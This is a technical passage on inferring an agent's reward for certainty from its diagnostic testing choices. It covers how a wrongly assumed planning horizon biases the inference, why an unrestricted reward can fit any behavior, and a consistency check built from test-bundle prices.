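
An analyst who assumes the wrong horizon can make two opposite mistakes:

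- The agent looks one step ahead, but the analyst assumes that it plans perfectly. Stopping after one reading would be best only if a correct diagnosis earned less than about 0.69 instead of 1, so the analyst concludes that the agent cares less about being right than it does, or that it dislikes gathering information.
- The agent plans perfectly, but the analyst assumes that it looks one step ahead. The second test then seems to have no use, and the analyst explains it with a reward for certainty. A weight between about 0.27 and 0.77 per bit fits the agent's stopping rule, although the true weight is zero.

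Jarrett and van der Schaar simulated an agent that looked only one step ahead, then deliberately fitted its behavior with a model that assumed optimal planning. The agent demanded more evidence for one diagnosis than for the other, and the fitted model represented this as different penalties for missing each disease. Jarrett and van der Schaar present the result as a description of what the agent in effect prioritizes. This can be a fair summary of what the agent did, but it may predict behavior poorly in a task where the planning horizon matters differently.

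They also give the remedy, which is to infer how the agent plans along with what it rewards. The analyst should test each candidate reward with several planning horizons, and should measure the agent's horizon on tasks where nothing is hidden, since a desire for information cannot affect its choices there.

Selling tests in bundles can also help. Suppose each test costs 0.04 and the agent is 80% sure of its diagnosis. An agent with an ordinary reward that looks only one step ahead refuses a single test, but it buys a bundle of two for 0.08 because together they raise its chance of being right by 0.096. An agent that earns one unit of reward per bit of certainty buys the single test, and so does a good planner with an ordinary reward. Refusing one test but buying two is therefore a sign of a short horizon.

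### Letting a flexible reward fit anything

An analyst who puts no limits on ρ can explain almost any behavior. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. In their framework, an observer attributes to a system a goal and a model of its environment, and the attribution is acceptable if the system's behavior would be the best way to reach that goal given that model. A system usually has many acceptable attributions and always has at least one, though that one may be trivial. For example, if a goal is met whatever the system does, every behavior is equally good.

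In the machine example, an unrestricted ρ can fit any pattern of testing. Suppose the agent looks one step ahead, and the analyst may assign any reward to each belief that the readings can produce. The agent runs a test if its expected reward afterward exceeds its present reward by more than 0.05. The analyst can choose the rewards for two neighboring beliefs freely, then set the reward for each further belief so that the agent tests or stops exactly as observed. Some ρ will therefore perfectly fit even an agent that tests only when "sound" readings lead by an even number, so the fit provides no evidence that the agent cares about its beliefs.

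The usual remedy is to limit the candidate rewards to a few shapes chosen in advance, such as negative entropy, top probability and a threshold. The marginal likelihood penalizes a shape with many parameters if most of their values fit the behavior badly. But the size of this penalty depends on the prior, so the analyst should also check predictions in new environments.

One such check works for any ρ. A sensor that is right 94.1% of the time moves a fifty-fifty belief as far in one reading as the ordinary sensor does when its readings lead by two. The agent could reach the same beliefs by running ordinary tests until one kind of reading led by two. On average, this would take 1.47 tests at fifty-fifty and 1.47 tests at 80% certainty. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule and earns ρ once, for the belief it ends with, the values of the tests must therefore satisfy

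value of the better test at fifty-fifty = 1.47 × (value of an ordinary test at fifty-fifty + value of an ordinary test at 80%)

where the last term averages over being 80% sure of "sound" and 80% sure of "faulty". The analyst can measure each value as the highest price the agent will pay when it can buy only that test. For negative entropy, the right side is 1.47 × (0.278 + 0.182), or 0.677 bits, which is what the better test provides. For top probability, both sides are 0.441.

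An agent whose reward is the size of each change in its belief fails the check. It values the ordinary test at 0.3 and 0.19, and from those values the formula predicts 0.72 for the better test. The agent values the better test at only 0.44, so no choice of ρ can explain all three values.
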